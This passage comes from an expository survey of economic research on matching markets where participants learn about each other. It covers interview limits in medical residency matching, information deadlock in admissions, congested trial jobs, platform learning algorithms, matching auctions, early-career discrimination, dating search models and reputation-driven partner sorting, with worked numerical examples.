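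Clients may not reach the better arrangement on their own. In the example with four clients, if an interview costs between 0.09 and 0.23, no client can gain by changing only its own list under either arrangement, so both are equilibria. Lee and Schwarz suggest that dividing a market by region or field could help, even if the division is arbitrary. An academic department with no preference between fields might still benefit from searching in only one, if other departments did the same.

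### Interview hoarding

Workers in that model accept every invitation. In the American market for medical residencies, travel costs and time away from clinical training used to limit how many interviews a doctor could accept. Interviews moved online for the 2020–21 season, which saved doctors much of that money and time but saved hospitals little time. *Interview hoarding* (Manjunath and Morrill, 2023) studies what happens when doctors can accept more interviews but hospitals don't offer more.

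In one model, hospitals invite the doctors they like best to interview and move down their lists when doctors decline. Doctor-proposing deferred acceptance then matches doctors and hospitals that have interviewed each other. In one example, hospital 1 holds two interviews and the other three hospitals hold one each. At first, doctor 1 can accept two invitations and the other doctors can accept one each. Every doctor's limit then rises by one.

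| | Interviews before | Job before | Interviews after | Job after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | Hospitals 1 and 4 | Hospital 1 | Hospitals 1, 3 and 4 | Hospital 1 |
| Doctor 2 | Hospital 1 | None | Hospitals 1 and 2 | Hospital 2 |
| Doctor 3 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 2 | None | None |
| Doctor 4 | Hospital 3 | Hospital 3 | None | None |
| Doctor 5 | None | None | None | None |

Doctor 1 is every hospital's first choice and goes to hospital 1 in both cases. Her extra interview doesn't help her, but it takes the only place that doctor 4 could have had. Doctor 2 gains a job, which leaves doctor 3 without one, and one more hospital ends up with no doctor.

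Manjunath and Morrill proved that when doctors decline fewer interview invitations, those who already had a job cannot gain. Hospitals have no reason to go further down their lists, so any new interview a doctor gets is with a hospital she previously turned down, which she likes less than every hospital whose invitation she accepted. A doctor can gain only if she had no job and formed a blocking pair with a hospital whose interview she had declined. Since about 94 per cent of graduates of American medical schools find a place through the match, few could benefit.

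As a remedy, Manjunath and Morrill propose giving both sides the same interview limit. Suppose all doctors rank the hospitals alike, all hospitals rank the doctors alike, and everyone can have 25 interviews. The top 25 doctors and the top 25 hospitals then interview only each other, the next 25 on each side do the same, and the final matching is stable. These interviews also have perfect overlap in Lee and Schwarz's sense. If only the doctors' limit rises to 50, the top 25 doctors fill every interview place at the top 50 hospitals, and 25 of those hospitals are left unmatched.

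Equal limits also worked well in simulations where rankings only partly agreed. With 470 doctors, 400 hospitals and 25 interviews per hospital, removing a limit of 25 interviews per doctor harmed, on average, 334 doctors and helped fewer than one. Without the limit, about 68 doctors took at least 36 interviews each, and 355 had none.

In the model behind these results, doctors and hospitals already know their preferences, so they learn nothing from interviews. Doctors also don't plan ahead by accepting a "safety" interview with a hospital that is sure to want them. Manjunath and Morrill acknowledge that extra interviews could help doctors by informing them or by giving them a safety option. The theorem therefore identifies a harm from additional interviews but cannot show that it outweighs the benefits. Manjunath and Morrill expected the 2021 match to be worse than earlier ones, yet the organisers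 reported a high match rate. They suggest that hospitals may have filled places with safety candidates, in which case the match rate could be high even though the match was worse.

### Knowing which options to investigate

Even without a limit on interviews, people can waste effort on partners they could never match with. In *Information Acquisition in Matching Markets*, Immorlica, Leshno and colleagues (2020) studied college admissions where everyone knows how colleges rank students, but it takes effort for students to learn how much they like each college. In their model, an outcome is stable if no student who sees it can form a blocking pair or wants to investigate further. The second condition accounts for the option to keep investigating, which interim stability ignores.

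Immorlica and colleagues call an outcome regret-free stable if it is stable and every student has investigated colleges as efficiently as if she had arrived last and already known which ones would admit her. To know which would admit her, a student needs only each college's cutoff, the lowest rank at which it admits anyone. They proved that a regret-free stable outcome always exists when students' choices are consistent in a standard sense, as they are when students pay to inspect colleges one at a time. They also proved that no procedure is guaranteed to reach such an outcome in every market.

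A small example shows the difficulty. North and South are colleges with one place each. North ranks Leo first and South ranks Mia first, so Leo can have South's place only if Mia doesn't take it, and likewise for Mia and North. Students must visit a college before accepting a place. Each visit reduces a student's payoff by 1, and staying at home is worth 2. Leo learns by visiting whether North is worth 6 or 0 to him and whether South is worth 10 or 0. For Mia, South is worth 6 or 0 and North is worth 10 or 0. The two possible values are equally likely in every case.

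If both colleges are open to Leo, he should start with South, which gives him an expected payoff of 5.5 instead of 5. If Mia is going to take South, he should visit only North. He would therefore like to wait for Mia's decision, but she has the same reason to wait for his.

Suppose Leo visits South first. He may dislike it, visit North and take his place there. If Mia then likes South and takes it, Leo's visit to South was unnecessary because he could never have had a place there. Suppose instead that he visits North first and dislikes it. Mia can now have North, and if she likes it and takes it, South is open to Leo. If he likes South, he never needed to visit North. The same problem arises if Mia goes first.

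Immorlica and colleagues call this an information deadlock. It would arise even if students were honest and followed every instruction. Some markets avoid it because colleges can make offers in stages, starting with students whose options are already clear. The usual student-proposing version of deferred acceptance doesn't guide students in this way, because it asks them all for complete rankings at the start.

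A practical remedy is to estimate the cutoffs before students investigate. A clearing house could ask a random sample of students to investigate first, although they would bear an extra burden for everyone else's benefit. It could also use past cutoffs if these change little from year to year. Universities in Israel and Australia publish cutoffs estimated from earlier years. The Australian universities commit to theirs and adjust the number of places if demand differs from the forecast.

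## Markets with too few trial places

A trial often takes up the place that the worker hopes to keep. A hospital with funding for ten residents cannot try out an eleventh without sending someone away. In such a market, what one person can learn about a partner depends on who else wants the same place.

### Applying where others compete

*Learning through Transient Matching in Congested Markets* (Ferdowsian, 2024) models a labour market of this kind. In each period, every worker applies to one client. The clients see how well each applicant would suit them and fill their limited places. Workers learn how well a job suits them only by holding it, and rejected applicants learn only that the client turned them down. A match lasts one period, but a worker can apply to the same client again. At the end of each period, every worker has the same chance of retiring. The main results assume that both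 sides agree on how good each match is, and that experience with one client reveals nothing about the others.

A client hires its best applicants in every period, because turning down a good applicant to influence later applications would only delay the benefit of hiring her. It takes everyone above a threshold, nobody below it, and some share of those exactly at it. To a worker, each client is then one option in a bandit problem, but the odds of a payoff depend on how many good workers apply to that client.

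She can decide where to apply by calculating a Gittins index for each client. The index is the highest average payoff per period, with later periods discounted, that she can expect from trying the client and leaving at the best moment. Her best strategy is to always apply to the client with the highest index.

One of Ferdowsian's examples shows how competition changes the index. Scaled up to 1,000 workers, it has two clients, R with 500 places and S with room for everyone. Half the workers are "steady" and are worth 2 per period at R and very slightly less at S. The other half are "uncertain". They are worth 2 per period at S, but at R half of them would be worth 3 and the rest 0.5. The worker and the client each receive the stated value. Suppose each worker has a 40 per cent chance of staying in the market for another period, so a career lasts 1.67 periods on average.

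If R hired everyone who applied, an uncertain worker could try it, stay if she was worth 3, and otherwise leave after one period. Her index for R would be

(½ × 3 × 1.67 + ½ × 0.5) / (½ × 1.67 + ½ × 1) ≈ 2.06.

This is more than the 2 she can get at S, so she would try R. But the steady workers also apply to R, and R prefers them to anyone worth 0.5. A poor fit now earns nothing in the trial period, which lowers the index to 1.88. This is less than 2, so no uncertain worker applies, and the 250 who would be worth 3 at R never find out. They each form a blocking pair with R under the true preferences, but they have no reason to apply given what they know.

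If R could promise to hire every uncertain applicant, it would employ 250 good fits, 150 newcomers who are about to leave, and 100 steady workers. The workers' total payoff per period would rise from 2,000 to almost 2,025, and R's profit from 1,000 to 1,025. The steady workers who moved to S would lose almost nothing. But the promise would not be credible, because R would rather hire a steady worker whenever a poor fit applies.

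### How the thresholds settle

Workers' choices depend on the thresholds, and the thresholds depend on workers' choices. Ferdowsian used a condition called gross substitutes, which Kelso and Crawford introduced to matching theory in 1982, to prove that the two can be consistent. Here it means that when one client raises its threshold, demand for the other clients cannot fall. The higher threshold lowers that client's index for some workers, but the other indices stay the same because each depends only on the client's own threshold and what the worker knows about the job. Workers may therefore leave that client, but they have no new reason to leave any other.

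A step-by-step procedure can find an equilibrium. At first, every client accepts everyone, and workers apply wherever their index is highest. A client with too many applicants then raises its threshold until the workers it hires just fill its places. The workers it turns away may overfill another client, which then raises its own threshold. When a group of workers becomes indifferent between two clients, the procedure raises both thresholds together. It needs at most one step per client and resembles deferred acceptance with workers proposing.

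The equilibrium outcome is unique if the two sides agree on the quality of matches and workers are not indifferent between clients. If the sides disagree, the market may have several equilibria. When one equilibrium has thresholds at least as high as another's at every client, clients prefer the first and workers prefer the second. The two sides of an ordinary matching market disagree in a similar way about which stable matching is best.

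The equilibrium is generally inefficient because competition discourages workers from exploring. If a client has fewer places than good applicants, a rejection may mean a poor fit or bad luck, and a good worker may give up after one or two rejections. As careers grow longer, the pattern of applications approaches what it would be if all workers knew their own type. Even then, workers ignore the harm to those they displace, and some never learn their type.

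More information does not help every worker. In another example, a client has places for only half of the workers who suit it. If a headhunter tells all workers whether they suit this client, the poor fits stop applying there and compete for places at the other client. All the places were already full, so the poor fits gain exactly what the good fits lose. Without congestion, the same information would make every type of worker better off.

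### Putting a price on scarce jobs

A platform that assigns the work can take into account what everyone else loses when someone is given a trial. In *Matching while Learning*, Johari, Kamble and Kanoria (2018) studied a platform where new workers keep arriving, do N jobs each and leave. The platform's operator knows how often each type of worker succeeds at each type of job, but not which type a newcomer is, and tries to get as many successes per period as possible.

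In their introductory example, experts can do both easy and hard jobs well, while novices can do only easy jobs well. Suppose there are 50 experts, 50 novices and plenty of hard jobs. Everyone succeeds at easy jobs 90 per cent of the time. Experts succeed at hard jobs 80 per cent of the time and novices 20 per cent. The best use of the workers then depends on the number of easy jobs:

| Easy jobs | Price of an easy job | Best work for novices | Best work for experts | Costly mistake |
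|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0 | Easy | Easy | None |
| 70 | 0.1 | Easy | Easy or hard | Treating a novice as an expert |
| 30 | 0.7 | Easy or hard | Hard | Treating an expert as a novice |

The price is how much one more easy job would add to total output if the platform knew everyone's type. The platform subtracts it from the value of each match that uses an easy job, but nobody pays it. With 70 easy jobs, one more would let an expert move from a hard job to an easy one, raising that expert's output from 0.8 to 0.9, so the price is 0.1. After subtracting the price, a match with an expert is worth 0.8 in either job, while a match with a novice is worth 0.8 in an easy job and 0.2 in a hard one.

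These adjusted values determine whom the platform needs to test. With 120 easy jobs, everyone should do easy work, so the platform has no reason to identify experts. With 70, some experts have to do easy jobs anyway, so mistaking an expert for a novice does little harm, but mistaking a novice for an expert could lose the platform 0.6 on every later job. With 30, mistaking an expert for a novice is the more harmful error.

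The algorithm of Johari and colleagues first gives a newcomer a random mix of jobs until one type is at least log N times as likely as any other, where N is the number of jobs each worker does. It then gathers more evidence until the odds reach N to 1, but only against types for which a mistake would be harmful. If N is 100, the two thresholds are about 4.6 to 1 and 100 to 1. In the example, each success at a hard job multiplies the odds that the worker is an expert by four, and each failure divides them by four. With 70 easy jobs, the platform classifies a newcomer as a novice once she has two more failures than successes at hard jobs, but as an expert only once she has four more successes than failures.

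Testing experts sacrifices no output here, since hard jobs are among their best uses. Testing does reduce output when a worker's best job reveals nothing about her other skills. In another example, "programmers" and "gurus" are equally good at programming, but gurus are also good at design. To confirm that someone is only a programmer, the platform has to give her work that she will probably do badly. A design job loses 0.5 in adjusted output and a job needing both skills loses 0.4, but design is the better test because it loses less per unit of information, measured by how fast the logarithm of the odds grows. The loss per unit is about 0.60 for design and 0.73 for the mixed job. With 100 jobs per worker, the test takes about five or six design jobs and loses roughly 2.8 of the 50 successes that a programmer could otherwise expect. With 1,000 jobs, it loses about 4 of 500.

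Johari and colleagues define regret as the platform's loss per period compared with knowing every type from the start, rather than a participant's loss compared with a stable partner. If at least one type requires a costly test of this kind, regret is at least about

C × log N / N,

where C adds up the cost per unit of information over all the workers. Their algorithm matches this bound as N grows, including the constant C. If no type requires a costly test, its regret is at most of the order of log log N / N. They also simulated a practical version, which sets prices by the number of jobs waiting, in 350 markets where each worker did between 10 and 40 jobs. It did better than Thompson sampling, a standard bandit method, with the same kind of price adjustment, because that method went on exploring after the information had stopped being useful.

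These workers do not act strategically; they accept any assignment and do their best at it. If experts disliked hard jobs, they could fail a few on purpose and get easy work for the rest of their time on the platform. The platform also maximizes total output without checking whether a worker and a client would rather deal with each other directly.

### Bidding for the chance to learn

Participants often know things about their own preferences that a platform can learn only by asking. In *Matching Auctions* (2021), Fershtman and Pavan designed an auction in which the platform asks for bids in every period. On joining, each worker or client pays for a membership status, which determines how much weight their bids will carry. Each period, they bid for every possible partner, and can bid a negative amount for someone they dislike. A pair's score is the sum of its two weighted bids, minus the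 platform's cost of arranging the match. The platform chooses the matches with the highest total score, within its capacity and the participants' own limits.

Suppose the platform has room for one match and gives all bids full weight. Eva bids 5 for a client that bids 2 for her, and the best alternative pair bids a total of 5. Choosing Eva's pair raises the total score by 2, so she pays her bid minus 2, or 3. If she had bid 20, the score would have risen by 17 and she would still have paid 3. Her bid affects whether she gets the match but not what she pays, so she has no reason to exaggerate. Fershtman and Pavan proved that, under conditions on the fees and weights, it is an equilibrium for participants to join at once, choose the status meant for their type and bid honestly.

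When partners learn about each other by working together, the bids alone understate the value of a trial. In an earlier draft, *Re-matching, Experimentation, and Cross-subsidization*, Fershtman and Pavan therefore have the platform rank such pairs by an index like the one Ferdowsian's workers use. Suppose a new pair has an even chance of producing 10 or −2 per period, and a familiar pair always produces 5. The new pair's expected output is only 4, but the platform can keep the pair if it does well and end it if it does badly. If each period counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before, the new pair's index is about 8.9, compared with 5 for the familiar pair, so the new pair gets the trial. A 2016 version of *Matching Auctions* by Fershtman and Pavan finds that participants can bid what the next interaction is worth to them, without calculating the index themselves.

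A platform that wants to maximize welfare gives all bids equal weight, but one that wants to maximize profit does not. Participants know how keen they are on finding partners before they join, and the platform would like to charge the keenest more. To stop them from buying a cheaper status, it makes that status less attractive by giving the bids that come with it less weight. If θ measures keenness, G(θ) is the share of people who are no keener than that, and g(θ) is the density at that point, the weight is

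1 − (1 − G(θ)) / (θ × g(θ)).

If workers' keenness is spread evenly between 1.5 and 2.5, the weight rises from one-third for the least keen to 1 for the keenest. Suppose one of the least keen workers values a match at 3, the client bids 1, which gets full weight, and the match costs the platform 3. The match would create a net gain of 3 + 1 − 3 = 1, but its score is (⅓ × 3) + 1 − 3 = −1, so the platform doesn't arrange it.

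If nobody dislikes any partner and there are no capacity limits, a profit-seeking platform arranges too few matches and ends them too soon. If only the platform's capacity is limited, some pairs may meet more often than they should, but the total number of matches is still too low.

Some platforms may instead arrange too many matches. Suppose the same worker would lose 3 from a match that the client values at 2, and the match costs the platform nothing. The match would reduce welfare by 1, but the low weight means that the worker's loss counts as only 1 in the score. The score is therefore 2 − 1 = 1, and the match goes ahead. Limits on how many partners each participant can have may also lead to too many matches. A government that subsidized matches to correct a supposed shortage could therefore reduce welfare. These conclusions come from theory alone, and Fershtman and Pavan know of no market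 that uses their auctions.

### When one group gets the first trial

When trials are scarce, a tiny difference between workers can decide who gets one and have lasting effects. In *Early-Career Discrimination*, Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici (2026) study a client with one job and two workers from different social groups, here called Art and Bob. Nobody knows whether either worker is good or bad at the job. The client thinks Art has a 50 per cent chance of being good and Bob 49 per cent, so it tries Art first. What happens next depends on the kind of news the job produces.

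In some jobs, employers mainly notice successes, such as a salesperson landing a huge contract or a researcher making a major discovery. Suppose a good worker has such a success once a year on average and a bad worker never does. Each day without a success makes the client less confident in Art, and after about 15 days it puts the chance that he is good at 49 per cent. From then on, it divides the job equally between the two workers until one of them succeeds or neither looks promising enough to keep. Art has only about a 2 per cent chance of securing the job during his head start. As the initial difference between the workers shrinks, the head start gets shorter and their expected lifetime earnings become equal.

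In other jobs, such as flying a plane or guarding a prison, employers mainly notice failures. Suppose a bad worker has a serious failure once a year on average and a good worker never does. Now each day without news makes the client more confident in Art. After a year, its estimate of him has risen to 73 per cent, while its estimate of Bob is still 49 per cent. Bob gets a chance only if Art is bad, and only after Art has failed. When the two look almost identical at first, the ratio of Bob's expected lifetime earnings to Art's is close to

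(1 − p) × λ / (λ + r),

where p is the chance that Art is good, λ is the rate at which bad workers fail, and r is the discount rate. With a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, Bob can expect about 48 per cent of what Art earns. Faster learning hardly helps, because even if failures came to light immediately, the figure would be only 50 per cent. The gap is larger when most workers are good: if p were 90 per cent, Bob could expect less than a tenth of Art's earnings.

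Many jobs produce both kinds of news. The initial advantage fades if good workers reveal themselves faster than bad ones, and it persists otherwise.

The client gains almost nothing from this inequality. If it could not see which group the workers belonged to, it would choose between them at random, and they would have equal prospects. A pass-fail interview helps Bob less than this. He goes first only if he passes and Art fails, which happens at most a quarter of the time even when the interview is almost perfectly accurate. A detailed score can help him more, because it rarely produces a tie, which the client would break in Art's favor.

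The same contrast appears in a market with many clients and more workers than jobs. When clients track successes, they try workers from the favored group in turn and soon move on to the other group. When clients track failures, each keeps its first worker until he fails, then replaces him with another from the favored group, so workers from the other group wait until everyone in the favored group has been tried. The fewer jobs there are, the longer they wait and the wider the gap in earnings.

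At first, less favored workers cannot get a trial sooner by accepting lower pay. Bardhi and colleagues let wages adjust and look for matchings that are stable in Shapley and Shubik's sense, given what everyone currently believes. A worker's wage then equals the amount by which his expected output exceeds that of the least promising worker who still has a job. Because the favored workers initially outnumber the jobs, competition among them drives their wages to zero, and nobody can undercut them.

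An unpaid trial is still valuable because the worker's wage cannot fall below zero, and it rises as he avoids failure and clients become more confident in him. He loses the job if he fails, but after a year without a failure, his wage is about 23 per cent of what a good worker produces. The other group has had little or no chance to build a reputation, so the wage gap widens early in workers' careers and closes only slowly. If there are more good workers than jobs, the gap in average earnings never closes, because a gap in employment remains.

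Within limits, letting workers pay for a trial does not change who gets one. Both groups offer the largest payment allowed, so the favored workers keep their place in the queue and the clients collect the money. This holds as long as that payment is less than what the other group could hope to gain from working.

Bardhi and colleagues cite findings by other researchers that fit these predictions. The earnings gap between black and white workers in the United States grows with experience, and female surgeons get fewer referrals although their average ability in the data is only slightly lower. Neither finding isolates the mechanism, since continuing prejudice could produce the same patterns. A more direct test would compare occupations where performance records mainly show rare failures with those where they mainly show rare successes. The model predicts larger and more persistent gaps where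 the records mainly show failures, even between groups that start out almost equal. It also implies that a first job matters partly for the information it produces, an idea that Pallais tested in a hiring experiment.

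## Dating and careers: whether like still pairs with like

In Becker's static model, everyone can judge everyone else and reach any partner at once, and supermodular output is enough to pair like with like. When couples need time to find each other and to learn whether they fit, like only tends to pair with like. When workers build public reputations together, this sorting can fail even though they are free to pair with their equals.

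### When to give up on a partner

*Learning in the Marriage Market*, by Antler, Bird and Fershtman (2022), describes a market where single people meet at random. They see at once how attractive the other person is, but not whether they are compatible. The more attractive either person is, the more likely they are to be compatible. A couple can date to find out, but dating has a cost and keeps both from meeting anyone else. In Das and Kamenica's simulations, by contrast, daters could ask out someone new every round.

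Only compatible couples ever "click." They do so at a constant average rate and marry as soon as it happens. A compatible marriage is worth 1 a year to each partner. An incompatible one is so unpleasant that nobody marries without a click. Marriages eventually end for outside reasons, and both partners then start searching again.

The couple's only decision is when to give up. Each month without a click makes them more doubtful, so the expected benefit of another month shrinks. The cost of that month stays the same: the cost of dating itself, plus what each could expect from spending the time on a search. One partner ends the relationship when the benefit no longer covers the cost. This happens when the estimated chance of compatibility falls to

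q* = (c + w)(r + δ) / (λ(1 − w)),

where c is the yearly cost of dating, w the yearly value of being single, r the discount rate, δ the yearly rate at which marriages end, and λ the rate at which compatible couples click.

In one example from Antler and colleagues, everybody is equally attractive and half of all couples are compatible. Compatible couples take a year to click on average, marriages last ten years on average, dating costs 1 a year, and the discount rate is 10 per cent a year. In the solved model, being single is worth about 0.15 a year. A click is then worth about 4.24 and another year of dating costs 1.15, so couples break up when the chance that they are compatible falls to 1.15/4.24, or 27 per cent. That chance starts at 50 per cent, falls to 38 per cent after six months without a click, and reaches 27 per cent just before the end of the first year. People date 3.2 partners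 for every marriage.

### Why couples date for too long

People who continue dating take into account that they are missing the chance to meet someone else, but they ignore that other single people are also missing the chance to meet them. Antler and colleagues proved that couples therefore date longer than is best for everyone.

In the example, a single person's expected lifetime payoff would be highest if all couples gave up after about nine months instead of twelve. Some compatible couples would part too soon, but it would be easier to meet someone new because 42 per cent of people would be single instead of 39 per cent. The payoff would rise by only about 1.5 per cent. This gain would disappear if couples could discover their compatibility instantly, because dating would then take nobody off the market.

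Unequal dating costs can correct the problem, since either partner can end the relationship and the one with the higher cost does so sooner. In the example, yearly costs of about 1.29 for one side and 0.71 for the other would produce the best dating time. But compared with equal costs, single people on the expensive side would be 26 per cent worse off and those on the other side 29 per cent better off, a large transfer for a small total gain. Even more unequal costs would make couples give up too soon. Slight overconfidence about meeting someone else would also shorten dating, without favoring either side.

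When everybody is equally attractive, the result also holds if partners can pay each other and split their joint gain equally. Antler and colleagues suggest that hiring processes and probationary periods may be too long for the same reason. This applies only if a trial reduces the time both sides spend looking elsewhere.

### Why closed classes break down

In earlier search models without dating, including one that Burdett and Coles published in 1997, people sort much more strictly. They accept or reject each other as soon as they meet. The most attractive people accept anyone above a certain cutoff. Everyone above it can therefore have the same partners, so they all adopt the same cutoff. They form a class whose members marry only each other, and the people below them form further classes in the same way.

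With dating, more attractive people have better prospects while single, so they lose more by staying with a partner they are unsure about, and they break up at a higher estimated chance of compatibility than less attractive people do. For a class to be closed, its members must be unwilling to date anyone just below its lower edge, even briefly. The least attractive members of the class are almost identical to those outsiders, so the other members would leave them almost as soon as they started dating. These least attractive members would hardly ever marry within the class and would do better with people below it. No equilibrium can therefore divide the market into two or more closed classes, as Antler and colleagues proved.

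Sorting can still appear in the chance that a meeting leads to marriage. If a couple starts with a chance q<sub>0</sub> of being compatible and gives up at q̂, that chance is

(q<sub>0</sub> − q̂) / (1 − q̂).

The formula holds because dating leads either to certainty or to a belief of q̂, and the two must average out to q<sub>0</sub>.

Suppose Ida and Sam have attractiveness 0.9, Meg and Tom have 0.6, and a couple's chance of compatibility is the product of the partners' numbers. Ida and Sam end a relationship when its chance of compatibility falls to 50 per cent, and Meg and Tom when it falls to 25 per cent. The more selective partner therefore decides when a relationship ends. As before, compatible couples click once a year on average.

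| | Chance of compatibility | Longest time dating | Chance of marriage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ida and Sam | 81% | 17 months | 62% |
| Ida and Tom | 54% | 2 months | 8% |
| Meg and Sam | 54% | 2 months | 8% |
| Meg and Tom | 36% | 6 months | 15% |

Tom is more likely to be compatible with Ida than with Meg. But if he meets them both, he is almost twice as likely to marry Meg as Ida, because Ida doesn't give him enough time. Sam is much more likely to marry Ida than Meg.

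Antler and colleagues call this pattern single-crossing in marriage probabilities. For any two people, potential partners above a certain level of attractiveness are more likely to marry the more attractive of the two, and those below it are more likely to marry the less attractive one. Couples like Ida and Tom still occur, but less often.

The pattern always holds if the chance of compatibility is supermodular, as the product in the example is. Ida's advantage over Meg is then largest with attractive partners, while her threshold is the same with everyone. Without dating, supermodularity would not be enough. Smith showed in 2006 that sorting then occurs if a better partner adds proportionally more for a more attractive person. When people must accept or reject a partner immediately, they compare that partner with what they expect from further search, so proportions matter more than absolute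 differences.

Sorting is not always good for the market as a whole. In another example from the paper, three-quarters of people have attractiveness 0.4 and the rest 0.5. The chance that two people are compatible is again the product of their attractiveness, which gives 16 per cent for two people of the lower type, 20 per cent for a mixed couple, and 25 per cent for two people of the higher type. A planner who could set dating times, but didn't know who was compatible, would stop people of the higher type from dating each other. They would find a spouse fairly easily anyway, and having them date only the lower type shortens the longest searches. Becker's pairing maximizes output when matching takes no time, but here the time people spend alone also counts.

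### Easier meetings and faster learning

A dating app can help people meet more partners or help them learn more about each partner. These improvements have opposite effects on how readily people give up. The table compares the earlier example, in which everybody is equally attractive, with two modified versions of it.

| | Original example | Meeting rate multiplied by ten | Learning rate multiplied by ten |
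|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of compatibility at breakup | 27% | 35% | 5% |
| Longest time dating | 11.8 months | 7.7 months | 3.6 months |
| Partners per marriage | 3.2 | 4.2 | 2.1 |

When it is easier to meet people, singles are quicker to move on. The effect is weaker than the tenfold change suggests, because more people are now dating or married, so a single person meets only about four times as many people as before. When couples learn faster, they continue until they are almost sure they are incompatible. They spend fewer months together only because they learn so much more each month.

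If people differ in attractiveness and can meet new partners almost instantly, they date only those who are as attractive as they are. They leave almost immediately if they do not click, so the number of partners per marriage grows without limit. If people can instead learn about each other almost instantly, everyone is willing to date everyone. Antler and colleagues associate faster meeting with apps such as Tinder and Bumble, and faster learning with apps such as Hinge and OkCupid, where users provide more information about themselves.

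Even if people meet instantly, some are unmarried at any given time because couples still need time to click. If compatible couples click once a year on average and marriages last ten years, about 11 per cent of people with attractiveness 0.9 would be unmarried, compared with 22 per cent of those with 0.6.

Whether people keep changing partners endlessly depends on how couples learn about their compatibility. Suppose they learn mainly from bad surprises that reveal incompatibility, such as a serious conflict, rather than from good ones that reveal compatibility. Each month without a bad surprise then makes them more confident, so a couple that wanted to start dating has no reason to stop until one occurs. Antler and colleagues showed in a supplement to the paper that the number of partners in this case stays limited however easy it is to meet people. If any two people have at least a 25 per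 cent chance of being compatible, nobody dates more than four partners per marriage on average. Sorting also occurs in this case without supermodularity, provided that leaving a bad marriage is costly enough. Bardhi and colleagues found a similar contrast in early careers, where the effects of a small initial advantage depended on whether employers mainly noticed successes or failures.

Evidence from American marriage markets is mixed. In *What Happens When Dating Goes Online*, Ershov, Fong and Yildirim (2026) found that desktop dating sites reduced sorting by education and employment, while mobile sites reduced sorting by employment but increased it by race. These results contradict the simple prediction that easier meetings strengthen every kind of sorting. They are not a clean test of the dating model, because online dating can change market size and the quality of information as well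 as search costs, and education is only part of what makes someone attractive.

The increase in sorting by race that Ershov and colleagues found fits a related model. In *Search, Dating, and Segregation in Marriage*, Antler, Bird and Fershtman (2024) assume that couples from different backgrounds find it harder to learn whether they are compatible. Some segregation then occurs even if nobody is prejudiced, and a radical improvement in search technology makes the segregation complete. When another partner is easy to find, people have less reason to spend time on someone who is harder to get to know. Prejudice could also increase sorting by race, so the finding does not establish that this explanation is correct.

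### Careers with public reputations

In the dating model, compatibility is specific to each couple. Future partners learn nothing from a failed relationship, and everyone's attractiveness stays the same. In many careers, by contrast, results are public and affect who will want to work with someone next.

In *Dynamic Matching and Evolving Reputations*, Anderson and Smith (2010) study workers who pair up in every period. Each worker is good or bad, but nobody, including the worker, knows which. A worker's reputation is the probability of being good, given all past results. Everyone sees what each pair produces and updates both reputations by Bayes' rule. Expected output is supermodular, and workers can change partners without delay or cost.

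With only one period, Becker's argument would apply to reputations, and workers would pair with others of the same reputation. With more periods, a match also produces information, and the most informative partner may not be the most productive one. Anderson and Smith found that this assortative matching fails when workers care enough about the future.

### A two-period illustration

A simple example shows the conflict. A pair produces 1 if both workers are good and 0 otherwise. Half the workers in a large market are already known to be good. The other half are newcomers, each good with probability 0.8. Everyone works for two periods and can change partners in between.

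With two known workers and two newcomers, if like pairs with like in period one, the known pair produces 1 and the newcomers produce 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 on average, for a total of 1.64. If each known worker pairs with a newcomer instead, the two pairs produce 0.8 each, for a total of 1.6, which is 0.04 less.

But pairing a newcomer with a known partner also reveals whether the newcomer is good, because he succeeds if he is good and fails if he is bad. When two newcomers fail together, nobody can tell whether one or both are bad, and each still has a 44 per cent chance (0.8/1.8) of being good.

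In period two, workers pair with others of the same reputation because there is no later period in which to use what they learn. After mixing, every good worker can find a good partner. On average, 3.6 of the four workers are good, so they produce 1.8. If like paired with like at first, the known pair produces 1 again, as do the 64 per cent of newcomer pairs that succeeded. Two workers who failed together cannot both be good, so they find new partners among other workers who failed. These new pairs succeed with probability 0.44 × 0.44, or about 20 per cent.

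| Output per four workers | Like with like at first | Mixed at first |
|---|---|---|
| Period one | 1.640 | 1.600 |
| Period two | 1.711 | 1.800 |
| Total | 3.351 | 3.400 |

Mixing adds 0.089 in period two, more than twice the loss it causes in period one. It is worthwhile if period two counts at least 45 per cent as much as period one.

If newcomers are good with probability p, mixing them with known workers loses (1 − p)² in the first period and gains p(1 − p)/(1 + p) in the second. With equal weight on both periods, mixing is better when p² + p is greater than 1, or p is above about 0.62. Below that, known workers lose too many of their own chances to partners who turn out to be bad.

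The market can reach this arrangement if partners are free to set their pay. A known worker could earn 0.5 in period one with another known worker and has no reputation to build, so she will accept a newcomer only if she gets at least 0.5 of the expected 0.8. The newcomer then gets at most 0.3, less than the 0.32 he could expect with another newcomer. He may accept the lower pay because the result will reveal his ability, which raises his expected pay in period two from about 0.36 to 0.40.

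### Why patience works against sorting

The newcomer gains from the test because a worker's future pay rises faster and faster with reputation. In period two, a worker with reputation x pairs with an equal and earns half of x². A reputation of 0.8 is worth 0.32, but an 80 per cent chance of a reputation of 1 and a 20 per cent chance of 0 are worth 0.40 on average. Pay rises this way because output is supermodular, which is also why sorting is attractive in the last period. Supermodularity therefore makes information valuable in the first period.

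In a 2001 working paper, *Assortative Matching, Reputation, and the Beatles Breakup*, Anderson and Smith proved that this holds generally in the two-period model. If everyone pairs with an equal, any worker whose type is uncertain would learn more with a partner who is certainly good or certainly bad. Some workers must therefore pair with someone who isn't their equal if the second period has enough weight.

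Where sorting fails depends on what a pair's output reveals about each worker. In the illustration, a good result shows that both workers are good, but a bad result shows only that at least one is bad. Workers known to be good are therefore the useful test partners, and sorting fails near the top. If a pair instead failed only when both workers were bad, a partner known to be good would guarantee success and reveal nothing. The useful test partners would then be workers known to be bad, and sorting would fail near the bottom.

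Long careers make the analysis harder, because workers' types eventually become known whoever they work with. As workers become more patient, both the output lost in one unequal match and the information gained from it matter less. Anderson and Smith nevertheless proved that, when workers are patient enough, sorting fails near the top or the bottom if the production technology meets at least one of two conditions. Nearly all technologies do when output can take many values. In their check of randomly generated technologies, only 43 in a billion met neither condition with three possible levels of output, and only one in a billion with six.

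Successful teams of equals tend to break up when output mainly shows whether both partners are good. Two good workers may start as partners with middling reputations. As results accumulate, everyone becomes nearly certain that both are good, and each becomes more valuable as a partner for someone less established. Anderson and Smith compare this to the Beatles, whose members went on to form groups with lesser-known musicians, and to professors who write papers with graduate students. These examples illustrate the model but aren't evidence for it, and the model leaves out friendship, quarrels and skills that are useful in only one team.

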